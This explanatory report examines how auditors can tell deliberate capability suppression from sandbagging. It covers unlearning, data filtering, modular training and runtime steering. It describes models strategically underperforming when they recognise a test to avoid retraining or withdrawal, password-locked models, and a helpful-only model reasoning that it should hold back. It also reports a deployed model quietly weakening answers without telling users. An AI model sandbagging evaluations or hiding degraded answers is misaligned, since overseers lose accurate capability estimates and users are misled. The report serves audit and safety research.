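# Telling Sanctioned Capability Suppression from Learned Underperformance in AI Audits

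## What a low score can mean

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, such as writing software, answering questions in virology or breaking into a computer. Companies and governments use these tests to judge how dangerous a model is and which safeguards it needs. The results are only useful if a model that can do a task also does it in the test. A model might not, either because its developers deliberately weakened it in a domain they consider risky or because training unintentionally left it performing below its ability. An auditor, meaning anyone whose job is to check such results, has to tell these cases apart, even though their scores can look the same.

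Suppose a model scores 30% on a cybersecurity test where earlier or similar models from the same developer score around 70%. These numbers are invented but realistic. CyberGym is a benchmark of 1,507 tasks in which an AI agent has to reproduce a known vulnerability in open-source software from a general description of the weakness. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that four Claude models running without safeguards solve between 65.2% and 83.1% of the tasks at the first attempt, so a similar model at 30% would stand out. Opus 4.8 itself scores 78.8% without safeguards and 1.0% with them. The safeguards are probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations, that block suspicious requests. The underlying model was the same in both cases, so even a gap of nearly 78 points can appear without any loss of capability.

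### Capability and score

A model's capability is what it can do when it is set up well and not holding back, rather than its score on a given test. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose more precisely that a model can do X just when it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". They put "tried" in quotation marks to avoid assuming that models are agents. "Reliably" matters because a program that outputs random words will occasionally produce a correct answer. The success also must not be a coincidence, as it is when a model instructed to answer "57" to every question gets 23 + 34 right without doing the addition.

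Failure is a poor guide to ability when the test conditions are bad. Harding and Sharadin imagine a man who can tell Ming vases from forgeries but makes mistakes in a dim room; he still has the skill. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar problem with base models, which have not yet had the training that makes them usable assistants. A base model may fail a test because it cannot answer in the required format, even though the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers show that it has the competence.

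Elicitation is any method for bringing a model's measured performance up to its capability, from better prompts to further training. How much elicitation is fair depends partly on what counts as part of the model. Harding and Sharadin count only the architecture and the weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and treat prompts, sampling settings and content filters as conditions of the test. But they allow that a feature fixed across every evaluation can reasonably count as part of the model. Opus 4.8 therefore has two defensible scores on CyberGym, 78.8% for the weights and 1.0% for the product with its filters on. Auditors have to state which of the two they are measuring.

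### Where the missing points might have gone

The simplest explanation for the 30% score is that the model cannot do better. It may be smaller than related models, or its training data may have contained less code. This is also the hardest explanation to prove. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) lists as an open problem how to show that a model lacks a capability without testing it on every possible input.

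A low score can also result from poor elicitation, which is the evaluator's fault. The test software may cut off the instructions, or the agent may lack a tool it needs. Small oversights can change scores a lot. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model has to speed up the training of a small language model. In all earlier runs, the company had let the test use whatever processor was free. When it standardized the processor and reran the test in June 2026, the speedup for the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rose from 22.33 times to 35.52 times, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

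A model can also score low because it refuses. A cybersecurity test contains prompts that look like requests for help with a crime, and developers train models to decline these. Refusals are usually easy to spot in the transcripts, and evaluators avoid most of them by testing a helpful-only model, which is trained without refusals so that they can measure dangerous capabilities. Refusal training can also make a model decline harmless work.

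A low score can also come from sanctioned suppression, in which the developer deliberately reduces a model's capability in a chosen domain. Methods include filtering the training data, unlearning (changing a trained model's weights so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge or skills) and controls that act while the model runs. In a post quoted by ITPro, Anthropic wrote of training Claude Opus 4.7 that "we experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities", meaning cyber capabilities. Help Net Security's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with automated cybersecurity safeguards* reported that the model also shipped with filters that block high-risk requests. Without the filters, Opus 4.7 scored 73.1% on CyberGym, ten points below the stronger Claude Mythos Preview. Nobody can tell from the two scores how much of that gap comes from the deliberate reduction and how much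 from Opus 4.7 being a weaker model anyway.

To check a suppression, an auditor needs the declared scope, the developer's written statement of which tasks the suppression should affect, by how much, and which it should leave alone. A sentence about "efforts to differentially reduce" capabilities is too vague for this because it doesn't list the tasks or state how large the reduction should be.

A suppression can also lower performance outside its declared scope, and this loss is collateral damage. It can happen easily in cybersecurity because attack and defence share most of their skills. By default, Anthropic's filters for Opus 4.8 block the development of exploits but not the detection of vulnerabilities, which has many innocent uses. If a developer had declared a suppression of exploit writing only, and the test with the 30% score consisted of finding bugs, the deficit would be collateral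 damage even though it resulted from a deliberate decision. A reference checkpoint, a saved version of the same model without the suppression, would make the comparison much easier.

The remaining cause is learned underperformance, which some writers call "emergent": training leads a model to perform below its capability without the developer asking for it. On the training-speed test, Opus 4.8 averaged a speedup of 32.64 times, compared with 50.67 times for its predecessor, Opus 4.7. The transcripts showed that Opus 4.8 typically stopped after one round of follow-up improvements and judged the result good enough. Its best attempts came close to those of Opus 4.7, so Anthropic concluded that the model probably has the capability but uses it less consistently. If training taught the model to stop early, this is an ordinary case of learned underperformance.

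### What "sandbagging" covers

When a model scores suspiciously low, most people call it sandbagging. *AI Sandbagging* (van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard definition, "strategic underperformance on an evaluation", and notes that either the developer or the AI system itself may have an incentive to make an evaluation understate what the system can do. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2024) defines both terms. "Strategic" means that the developers or the system initiated the underperformance deliberately, and "underperformance" means that the capabilities shown are meaningfully below the actual ones.

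A company that tells its model to fail a test is therefore sandbagging, and so is a model that fails on its own initiative, so calling a result sandbagging does not establish who is responsible. Others use the word more narrowly. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) uses it for a model concealing its true capabilities. Anthropic's Mythos 5 system card reserves it for a system that might intentionally and selectively underperform when it can tell that it is being tested before release, and classes refusals and odd habits as "mundane underperformance".

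The wide definition also comes close to covering publicly known suppression. When a developer masks its model's hacking skills and announces it, the low score results from the developer's deliberate choice, and it lies below the model's actual capability if the skills are still in the weights. This case falls outside the definition because the developer's purpose is to limit what users can do with the model. The low test score is a by-product, whereas in sandbagging it is the goal of a person or the model.

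### Three separate questions

An auditor can clear up much of the confusion about a low score by asking separately whether the capability is still in the weights, who caused the deficit, and whether the deficit depends on the model being tested.

Whether the capability survives depends on how deeply the model was changed. In *Position*, Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) stress the difference between suppressing a capability and removing it, and point out that many methods intended to remove capabilities only suppress them. The usual way to check is a recovery test, which measures how much training, or what change to the model's internals, brings a missing capability back. Recovery does not by itself show that the model had the capability before the test, because enough training will teach a model things it never knew.

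It can be hard to tell who caused a deficit even when the answer is simple. Fortune (2026) reported that when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the model at first gave deliberately weakened answers to some requests about building frontier AI systems without telling the user. Anthropic said this affected roughly 0.03% of traffic. A user who got one of these answers could not have known whether the company, the model or a badly worded question was to blame. Within days, Anthropic replaced this with a fallback that sends flagged requests to a weaker model instead of the one the user chose.

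That weakening applied in ordinary use, so it did not depend on testing. A deficit that appears only during testing is more worrying. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes how a model that recognises a test may underperform on cyberattack tasks to avoid the retraining or withdrawal that a high score could lead to.

| Cause | Still in the weights? | Who brought it about? | Depends on being tested? |
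|---|---|---|---|
| Real lack of ability | No | Nobody in particular | No |
| Poor elicitation | Yes | The evaluator | Yes, on how the test is set up |
| Refusal | Usually | The developer, through refusal training | No, on what the request looks like |
| Sanctioned suppression, as declared | Depends on the method | The developer, on purpose | No |
| Sanctioned suppression that has spread | Depends on the method | The developer, by accident | No |
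| Learned underperformance | Yes | Training, unasked | Sometimes |
| *Mixed:* shallow unlearning that leaves a model hiding the skill | Yes | The developer chose the reduction but not the hiding | Possibly |
| *Mixed:* helpful-only model that still hesitates | Yes | Probably leftover safety training | Unknown |
| *Mixed:* developer hides a skill from evaluators only | Yes | The developer, on purpose and in secret | Yes |

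Taylor and colleagues discuss shallow unlearning, in which a developer tries to remove a dangerous capability but produces a model that still has it and conceals it. They suspect that training against refusals can fail in a similar way, by replacing open refusals with quiet underperformance.

Anthropic found a mild example of hesitation in a helpful-only version of Mythos 5, a model meant to hold nothing back. The company had another model grade 2,440 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests, and a researcher read the nine that scored highest for signs of trouble. In two of them, the helpful-only model reasoned during a biology task that it should not try too hard at the harmful part. Anthropic could not tell whether this made the answers worse.

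### What each mistake costs

Suppose the auditor of the 30% model reads in the release notes that its cyber skills were reduced, and looks no further. If the model was holding back under test, the developer will release it with safeguards suited to a 30% score. Taylor and colleagues warn of this outcome, in which neither users nor third parties understand the risk. By accepting the release notes as the explanation, the auditor also leaves other suspect results unquestioned, since a model that holds back on hacking tasks may do the same on biology.

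Auditors can also easily accuse a model of sandbagging when its developer has openly limited it. In the game that Taylor and colleagues ran, a red team trained five models and a blue team had to find the ones that underperformed on purpose. In the first phase, when the blue team could not train the models, it caught one of the two sandbaggers, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three harmless models. The red team had given the harmless models strange habits, such as piling up double negatives, to cause false alarms, so the result does not estimate the false-alarm rate in ordinary audits. Still, a developer whose openly limited model is accused of sandbagging has less reason to be open next time. Training the model to remove the suspected sandbagging may do more harm than the accusation. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers do this with examples from the test itself, which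 could restore a dangerous skill that the developer had masked.

An auditor can also certify a model as safe when the capability is only hidden, even if the developer is honest. Permission to suppress a skill is not evidence that the skill is gone. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* separates two limits that a safety claim may need. The first is on how much dangerous performance an adversary could get out of the model by fine-tuning it or building tools around it. The second is on the model's behaviour in use, where an input that never came up in testing might "unlock" the dangerous behaviour. A score of 30% on the standard test establishes neither limit, and if the weights leak, whoever stole them can do the fine-tuning that the auditor left out.

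### Facts that no score contains

Better tests would help with much of this, but they cannot always show whether a deficit was sanctioned. Suppose two developers' training runs end in identical weights. One developer removed hacking material from its data after a written decision, while the other lost the same material to a faulty cleaning script. Every test and every inspection of the models' internals would give the same result for both, yet only the first deficit is sanctioned. An auditor can tell the two cases apart only from the developers' records of what people decided and when.

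A low score also doesn't show why a developer made a model underperform. A password-locked model performs badly unless the prompt contains a set string. Taylor and colleagues built such models as model organisms, which are deliberately trained to show a behaviour so that researchers can test detection methods on cases where they know the truth. A company that wanted to get a dangerous model past a regulator could train exactly the same lock.

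## How developers suppress a domain in the weights

A developer who wants a model to be worse at virology or hacking can change the data before training begins or alter a finished model that already has the skill. The timing matters to an auditor because it largely determines what happens to the capability. The capability may be absent because the model never learned it, confined to a part of the network that the developer can switch off or delete, or masked, meaning it is still in the weights but no longer shows in the output.

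### Leaving the data out

Language models get most of their knowledge from pretraining, in which they learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text. The most direct way to suppress a domain is to remove its documents from that text. The developer scores every document with a classifier and drops those above a chosen threshold. The training procedure stays the same, but the removed documents never update the weights. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* mentions earlier work in which the company filtered information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of pretraining data.

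Filtering comes closest to making a capability absent, but a filtered model still does better on the missing subject than one might expect. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* with a "compute ratio", which compares a filtered model with a baseline trained on all the data. A ratio of 0.78 on a subject means the filtered model predicts text on that subject as well as the baseline did 78% of the way through its training. In their simplest experiment, they trained small models on two million children's stories sorted into 48 topics. Filtered models averaged 0.96 on the topics kept in their training data and 0.78 on the topics removed from it.

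The second figure is high because a story about aliens shares most of its words and grammar with every other story. With realistic data, the filtered models fell further behind on the excluded domains as they grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Roland and colleagues suspect that small models mostly learn general features of language, which they can get from any text, while larger ones also learn specialist content found only in the excluded documents. Filtered models therefore normally have some skill in the excluded domain, so an auditor can't take that skill as proof that the filter leaked.

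Filters let some of the targeted material through. When Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half of the training data and treated the unlabelled half as ordinary text, the filtered model's compute ratio on the domains it was meant to lack was 0.85. A real classifier won't miss half of the relevant documents, but it will miss some, and the developer's estimate of how many is one of the more useful things an auditor can ask for. Filtering is also expensive for a developer that wants to offer several versions of a model, since each version needs its own training run. It doesn't stop the model from using information that a user pastes into the prompt or that the model finds with a search tool.

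### Training less on one domain

A developer can also leave a domain in the data but limit how much the model learns from it. The developer can sample those documents less often, or leave the domain out of later training, where the model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. A model trained this way may know a great deal about software vulnerabilities from the documents but still be bad at exploiting them because it has had little practice. The capability is weaker than it would have been, but it is not absent or hidden, and further practice should improve it quickly.

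A related approach is to train a base model on filtered data, then train copies of it, each on one of the missing domains. Ordinary users get the base model and approved users get a copy. Roland and colleagues tried this on the children's stories, using the same total compute as one normal training run. The copies scored 1.03 on the topics added to them, slightly better than the baseline, but only 0.87 on the general stories that all of them had learned from. This approach helps an auditor because the developer has to keep two closely related models, one with the domain and one without it.

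### Modules that can be deleted

AE Studio, a software and research company, developed gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM) with Anthropic to get the effect of many filtered models from one training run. The method steers what the model learns about each sensitive domain into a separate small part of the network.

A transformer, the standard design for language models, consists of a stack of layers, and each layer contains a block of artificial neurons called an MLP. GRAM keeps this block as a "core" and adds several smaller blocks beside it, one for each domain. The output of the combined layer is

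$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

$h_{\text{in}}$ is the list of numbers entering the layer, and $h_{\text{out}}$ is the list leaving it. $E_1$ is the core block, $E_2$ to $E_N$ are the added modules, and each $m_i$ is a switch set to 1 or 0. The core's switch, $m_1$, is always 1.

During training, every batch of text carries a label. On a virology paper, the core and the virology module both help predict the next token, but the module does most of the learning because it is always updated, while the core and other shared weights are updated only with a set probability. On general text, the shared weights are always updated, and a randomly chosen module occasionally takes part too, so that the core works equally well with modules on or off. After training, the developer suppresses a domain by setting its module's switch to 0 or deleting the module.

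According to Anthropic's explanation, the shared weights are frozen while the model learns from sensitive text. In the experiments with realistic data, the freeze was only partial, because the shared weights still learned from about half of the sensitive batches. Letting the shared weights learn more from a domain improves the whole model, but deleting the module then removes less of the model's ability in that domain. Roland and colleagues measured this trade-off on the children's stories. With a complete freeze, the model scored 0.90 on general stories and 0.69 on topics whose modules they had removed. With no freeze, it scored 0.97 and 0.89.

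The realistic experiment used a model with 800 million parameters and four domains: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in Lisp, a rarely used programming language that stood in for a company's private code. The training data included 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens for each domain. Each domain had a module that could be turned on or off, so a single training run gave 16 possible configurations. The main comparison covered the five with one module on or none, and all four were on in a further test. GRAM came close to separately filtered models in both the capabilities it kept and those it removed, and turning on several modules together did not make any of them worse.

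These labels are less precise than a declared scope should be. The cybersecurity module was trained on research papers about operating systems and networking as well as security and cryptography, so deleting it would remove some knowledge that any systems programmer uses.

To see whether the removed knowledge was gone, Roland and colleagues played the part of an attacker with a small amount of data. They trained each suppressed model on 512 passages from a removed domain, for up to 200 passes, and kept the best result. GRAM resisted this about as well as data filtering. MaxEnt, a method that takes a finished model and trains it to be as uncertain as possible about the forget set, lost most of its effect. The published figures for the children's stories, where the attack was smaller still, show the difference:

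| Method | Score on removed topics | After brief retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| MaxEnt | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The filtered models also improved. They had never seen the topics before, so their gain can only be new learning. GRAM's gain was about the same size. MaxEnt returned almost to the baseline, which suggests that the knowledge had been there throughout. Roland and colleagues expect an attacker with much more data to make progress even against filtered models.

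They repeated the comparison at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, always with only the virology module on. GRAM's results were close to filtering's at each size, and both methods removed the other domains more thoroughly in the larger models. The evidence is weaker for the largest models because they trained the two largest sizes only once, and at 5 billion parameters GRAM's virology score was oddly high, which they attribute to its training settings. GRAM also did much better than filtering when half of the labels were missing, scoring 0.60 on the removed domains against filtering's 0.85. Their explanation is that once a module starts to specialise in virology, it also absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled virology papers.

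A model with a disabled module still has the whole capability. When Roland and colleagues gradually turned a module up from 0 to 1, the capability returned to its full level, while performance on general text stayed the same. Anyone who steals the complete weights can therefore turn the capability on. If the developer deletes the module before releasing the weights, anyone who wants the capability has to teach the model the domain again.

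GRAM is still a research method. Anthropic says none of its production models use it and is not sure any ever will. Nobody has tested it at the scale of leading models, and Roland and colleagues don't know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. All of their scores measure how well a model predicts text, but a model that predicts virology papers badly might still help with a laboratory task. The most fundamental problem, which filtering shares, is that some dangerous skills may overlap so much with ordinary ones that no method can separate them.

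### Unlearning after training

Developers must choose filtering or GRAM before pretraining begins. A developer who discovers a problem in a finished model needs unlearning. Most unlearning methods adjust the weights so that the model gets worse on a forget set and stays the same on a retain set. They differ mainly in how they define "worse".

Gradient ascent is the simplest. Ordinary training raises the probability that the model gives to the text in front of it, and gradient ascent lowers it by minimising

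$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

In this formula, $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $D_f$ is the forget set, and $x$ and $y$ are a prompt and the text that follows it. $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model assigns to $y$ after reading $x$, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over the forget set. Because a logarithm has no lower limit, the loss can keep falling however unlikely the forbidden text has become, and continued training eventually ruins the model's language in general. Developers usually add a second term that rewards good performance on the retain set, but this isn't always enough. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) tested LLMU, a method built around gradient ascent, on a model called Zephyr-7B. The model's accuracy on questions about hazardous biology fell only from 63.7%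 to 59.5%, while its score on a conversation test fell from 7.33 to 1.00, the lowest possible score.

Negative preference optimisation, or NPO, which Ruiqi Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2024, puts a brake on this process. It minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}(\theta) = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f}\left[\log \sigma\left(-\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

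The new symbols are $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the probability under the original model; $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, a function that squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1; and $\beta$, a positive number that sets the strength of the brake. If $r$ is the ratio $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, then each update equals the gradient ascent update multiplied by

$$w = \frac{2r^{\beta}}{1 + r^{\beta}}$$

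At the start the two models are identical, so $r = 1$ and $w = 1$, and NPO is the same as gradient ascent. As the text becomes less likely, $w$ shrinks towards zero. For example, with $\beta = 0.1$ and a passage of 100 tokens, making each token about 37% less likely makes the whole passage $10^{20}$ times less likely and reduces $w$ to about 0.02. The passage then has little effect on further training, so the model keeps more of its general ability than it would under gradient ascent. With a very small $\beta$, $w$ stays close to 1 and NPO turns back into gradient ascent.

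Both methods act on the model's outputs. They can make a sentence improbable without erasing the facts the model used to produce it, because nothing in either method forces the model to lose those facts.

Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, works on the model's internal activations instead. Li and colleagues introduced it along with their benchmark, WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help someone build biological, chemical or cyber weapons. RMU minimises a loss with two parts:

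$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f\sim D_f}\left[\frac{1}{L_f}\sum_{t\in x_f}\big\|h_\theta(t) - c\,u\big\|_2^2\right] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x_r\sim D_r}\left[\frac{1}{L_r}\sum_{t\in x_r}\big\|h_\theta(t) - h_0(t)\big\|_2^2\right]$$

The first part of the loss uses a passage $x_f$ of $L_f$ tokens from the forget set. For each token $t$, $h_\theta(t)$ is the list of activations at one chosen layer of the model. The vector $u$ is a random direction of length one that stays fixed throughout training, and the number $c$ sets how far along $u$ the activations should go. The double bars with the small 2s denote squared distance. This part is low when every token of hazardous text produces the same large, meaningless activations, which later layers can't easily process. The second part uses a passage $x_r$ of $L_r$ tokens from the retain set $D_r$. It keeps the activations close to $h_0(t)$,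 those of the original model, and $\alpha$ sets its weight in the loss.

Li and colleagues changed the weights of only three layers. They trained on biology papers and on cybersecurity documents from GitHub, not on the WMDP questions themselves. Yi-34B, one of the three models they altered, fell from 75.3% to 30.7% on the biology questions and from 49.7% to 29.0% on the cybersecurity questions. Random guessing would score 25% on either set. On MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, the model fell two points to 70.6%.

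The MMLU average doesn't show the damage to subjects close to the suppressed domain. Zephyr-7B kept its scores in college biology and college computer science but did far worse in virology and computer security, including at an introductory level. One reason is that the retain set consisted of general Wikipedia text. Li and colleagues had also collected retain sets of harmless biology and security text, but RMU worked better without them, because text so similar to the forget set tended to teach the model the hazardous material again. Without those sets, RMU lacked the information needed to separate harmless virology from dangerous virology.

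The original tests do not show whether RMU removes knowledge or only masks it. Probes trained on the altered models' activations answered the questions only slightly better than chance. An automated attack got answers from the unaltered Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps but still got gibberish from the altered version after 2,500. However, the attack was tried on only one question from each of two domains. Li and colleagues conceded that, since the method changes only three layers, it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". Later work on retraining supports the view that RMU masks knowledge.

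Andy Zou and colleagues proposed circuit breaking in 2024 for a slightly different purpose. They wanted to interrupt a model whenever it starts to produce something harmful, even if a user has tricked it past its refusals. The forget set therefore consists mainly of harmful replies rather than textbook knowledge. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CB}} = a\,\mathbb{E}_{x_f\sim D_f}\Big[\max\big(0,\ \cos(h_\theta(x_f), h_0(x_f))\big)\Big] + b\,\mathbb{E}_{x_r\sim D_r}\Big[\big\|h_\theta(x_r) - h_0(x_r)\big\|_2\Big]$$

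The term $\cos$ is the cosine of the angle between the new activations and the original ones. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, so the first part trains the model to process harmful replies in a direction unrelated to the original. RMU trains the activations toward a fixed target, while circuit breaking only requires them to leave their original direction. The second part keeps activations on ordinary text close to the originals, as in RMU. The numbers $a$ and $b$ balance the two parts, and $a$ shrinks during training while $b$ grows. A model trained this way tends to stop or produce nonsense partway through a harmful answer. The underlying knowledge is probably still there, which makes this the clearest case of masking among the four.

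### What Anthropic has disclosed about two models

Public information about suppression in commercial models is much vaguer than any of this. Anthropic said in its announcement of Claude Opus 4.7 that it had "experimented" with reducing the model's cyber capabilities. The company had just restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of that model's hacking skills, and it wanted to try new safeguards on a less capable model first. The announcement gives no target tasks, method, size of reduction or measured effect. The word "experimented" also leaves it unclear whether the reduction worked or whether the released weights contain it.

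Opus 4.7's test results don't show whether the suppression worked. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, by thezvi, collects figures from the model's system card. Opus 4.7 did about as well on CyberGym as its predecessor, Opus 4.6, which scored 74%. In a test that involves exploiting flaws in the Firefox browser, it achieved partial success in 45.2% of attempts, about twice Opus 4.6's 22.8%, but complete success in only 1.2%, up from 0.8%. Since Opus 4.7 was clearly better at programming in general, one might have expected a larger gain in complete exploits. Successful suppression would explain why there wasn't one, but so would a skill that appears only in still stronger models. An auditor would need a version of Opus 4.7 trained without the attempted suppression to tell which explanation is right.

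When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, it wrote in the system card that it "did not deliberately train Claude Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks" and that any cyber skills the model has probably come from its general ability. *Introducing Claude Opus 5* adds that the company avoided such training intentionally, as it had with Opus 4.8. Anthropic gave a similar account of the smaller Claude Sonnet 5, also attributing its cyber skills to general ability.

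The results show that this policy does little to limit a model's capability. ExploitBench asks a model to build working attacks on known flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Opus 4.8 produced 2 complete exploits and Opus 5 produced 99, although Anthropic had kept both away from cyber tasks. The stronger Claude Mythos 5 produced 132. On another test, which used open-source software, Opus 5 found flaws in 79.4% of targets and Mythos 5 in 80%, but Opus 5 turned only 4 of them into complete exploits, while Mythos 5 turned 13. That pattern fits a model that has read and written a lot of code without practising attacks, but also one that is just somewhat weaker than Mythos 5. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested an early version of Opus 5 and found it similar to Mythos 5 at attacking small, poorly defended company networks.

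Avoiding "tasks" is also a narrower commitment than avoiding data. A model can learn about vulnerabilities from ordinary web pages, and fixing a memory error is both a standard programming exercise and the first half of many exploits. The system card's description of the training data mentions filtering and classification but does not connect either to cybersecurity. An auditor could check the data sources in Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), a kind of document that EU law requires, but would also need Anthropic's definition of a cyber task, the list of tasks it excluded, and an estimate of the exclusion's effect. Without a reduction target, the auditor has no declared scope to check, and no score, high or low, would contradict the disclosure.

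### Traces in the records and the model

Each method should leave evidence in the developer's files and in the model's behaviour or weights. A module deleted before release is the hardest to detect from outside. In the realistic GRAM experiment, the core was the same size as the MLP block of a normal transformer, so the model left after deletion has the same shape as a normal one.

| Method | State of the capability | Trace in the developer's records | Trace in the model |
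|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Mostly absent | Classifier, threshold, counts of dropped documents, estimated miss rate | Weak on specialist content at every checkpoint; relearns slowly |
| Less training on the domain | Present but weaker | Sampling rates; list of excluded tasks | Knows facts but does badly at long practical tasks; improves with general ability |
| GRAM, module deleted | Mostly absent | Data labels, training settings, a complete checkpoint with the module | Looks like a normal transformer; behaves much like a filtered model |
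| GRAM, module switched off | Confined | Same, plus the switch settings for each version | Extra blocks in every layer; full skill returns when the switch is on |
| Gradient ascent | Masked | Forget set; checkpoints from before and after | Very low probability for forget-set text; often damaged language elsewhere |
| NPO | Masked | Forget set, value of β, checkpoints from before and after | Low probability for forget-set text; less general damage |
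| RMU | Probably masked | Forget and retain sets, chosen layer, values of c and α | Changes in only a few layers; large activations in one direction on hazardous text; losses in neighbouring subjects |
| Circuit breaking | Masked | Set of harmful replies; checkpoints from before and after | Activations at right angles to the original's on harmful text; answers that break off or turn to nonsense |

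## Suppression while the model runs

A developer can also leave the weights unchanged and weaken the model only on certain requests. Software around the model checks each request and, if it falls in a restricted area, interferes with the model's answer or sends the request to a different model. The model keeps its full capability, so it can be strong on one request and weak on the next. Anthropic limits its most capable public models this way, and in June 2026 it released one with a limit that users could not see.

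### From the classifier to the weaker answer

Suppression while the model runs depends on a classifier that estimates how likely a request is to belong to the restricted area. Developers can split the classification into two stages to save computing power. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a probe in Claude Opus 5 reads the model's internal activations on every request and passes anything suspicious to a second stage. The probe adds little computation because the model produces those activations anyway, and the second stage can be slower because it handles few requests.

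When the classifier fires, the simplest response is to change the prompt, for instance by adding a hidden instruction to keep the answer general. The model then processes the changed prompt as usual.

A steering vector acts inside the model. If $h$ is the list of activations at some layer and $v$ is a direction of length one that researchers have linked to a behaviour, the system can replace $h$ with one of these:

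$$h' = h + \alpha v \qquad\text{or}\qquad h' = h - (h\cdot v)\,v$$

The first version moves the activations along $v$ by $\alpha$, or in the opposite direction if $\alpha$ is negative. The second removes the part of $h$ that lies along $v$. Researchers often find $v$ by averaging the activations on texts that show the behaviour and subtracting the average on texts that don't.

The system can also load an adapter, a small set of extra weights. Developers make adapters by parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT), which trains these extra weights and leaves the original ones frozen. In the most common kind, each large weight matrix $W$ becomes

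$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ is a tall, narrow matrix and $A$ a short, wide one. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns and the narrow side of $B$ and $A$ is 8, the adapter adds about 65,500 numbers to 16.8 million, or 0.4%. A developer could train one on mediocre answers and add it only for flagged requests. Taking it away restores $W$ exactly.

The last option is a fallback, and what the user sees depends on how they reach the model. In the apps for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic switches the request to its latest Opus model and notifies the user. Through the API, the interface that programmers use, Anthropic blocks the request by default and returns a reason. Programmers can then retry it on another model or turn on automatic fallback.

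A thief who copies the weights gets the full capability, as with a switched-off GRAM module. Anthropic judged that a determined, well-resourced state would have a significant chance of gaining access to the model's unrestricted biological capabilities, for example by stealing the weights.

In practice, the suppression applies to whatever the classifier flags. If it flags ordinary debugging, the model performs worse at debugging, and if it misses a real attack, the model responds with its full capability. Auditors can also easily misread the resulting test scores. A test of dangerous capabilities consists almost entirely of requests in restricted areas, so the model scores poorly on it and well everywhere else. A model that recognised the test and held back would produce the same scores. An auditor who can turn the classifier off can immediately distinguish the two cases.

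### The hidden limit in Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two configurations. Claude Fable 5 was for the public, and Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, was for a small group of vetted partners. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 would handle certain Fable 5 requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation, which means training another model on Claude's outputs. Users would see a notice each time.

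The 319-page system card described different safeguards for a fourth restricted area, requests "targeting frontier LLM development". Examples included building pretraining pipelines, building the infrastructure for training on many machines, and designing AI chips. Anthropic wrote that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user" (Willison, 2026, *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*). Fable 5 would not fall back to another model, but would give a weaker answer itself, through methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors or PEFT. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (thezvi) quotes the end of the passage, which says Claude would "still respond helpfully".

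Anthropic expected the affected 0.03% of traffic to be concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations, so the overall figure is a poor guide to how often an affected customer would encounter the limit. If all the flagged traffic came from 0.1% of organisations, and these used Claude as much as the average organisation, the limit would affect 30% of their requests. If they used it more heavily, the share would be smaller, though probably still far more than 0.03%.

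The company imposed the restriction to avoid speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. Its terms of service already forbade using Claude to develop competing models, but the developers it worried about most were likely to ignore the terms. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reported that a spokesperson later also cited the national security risk that foreign adversaries could use Claude to optimise their own chips.

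According to Anthropic, early prototypes of the safeguard "caused repeated reasoning failures". The company compared these to "answer thrashing", in which a model switches back and forth between answers without settling, and reported that the affected copies of Mythos 5 showed apparent distress. The launched version did not raise Anthropic's measures of distress above the unrestricted model's levels. A steering vector or adapter that is slightly too strong can therefore produce confused reasoning that an auditor might mistake for a training fault.

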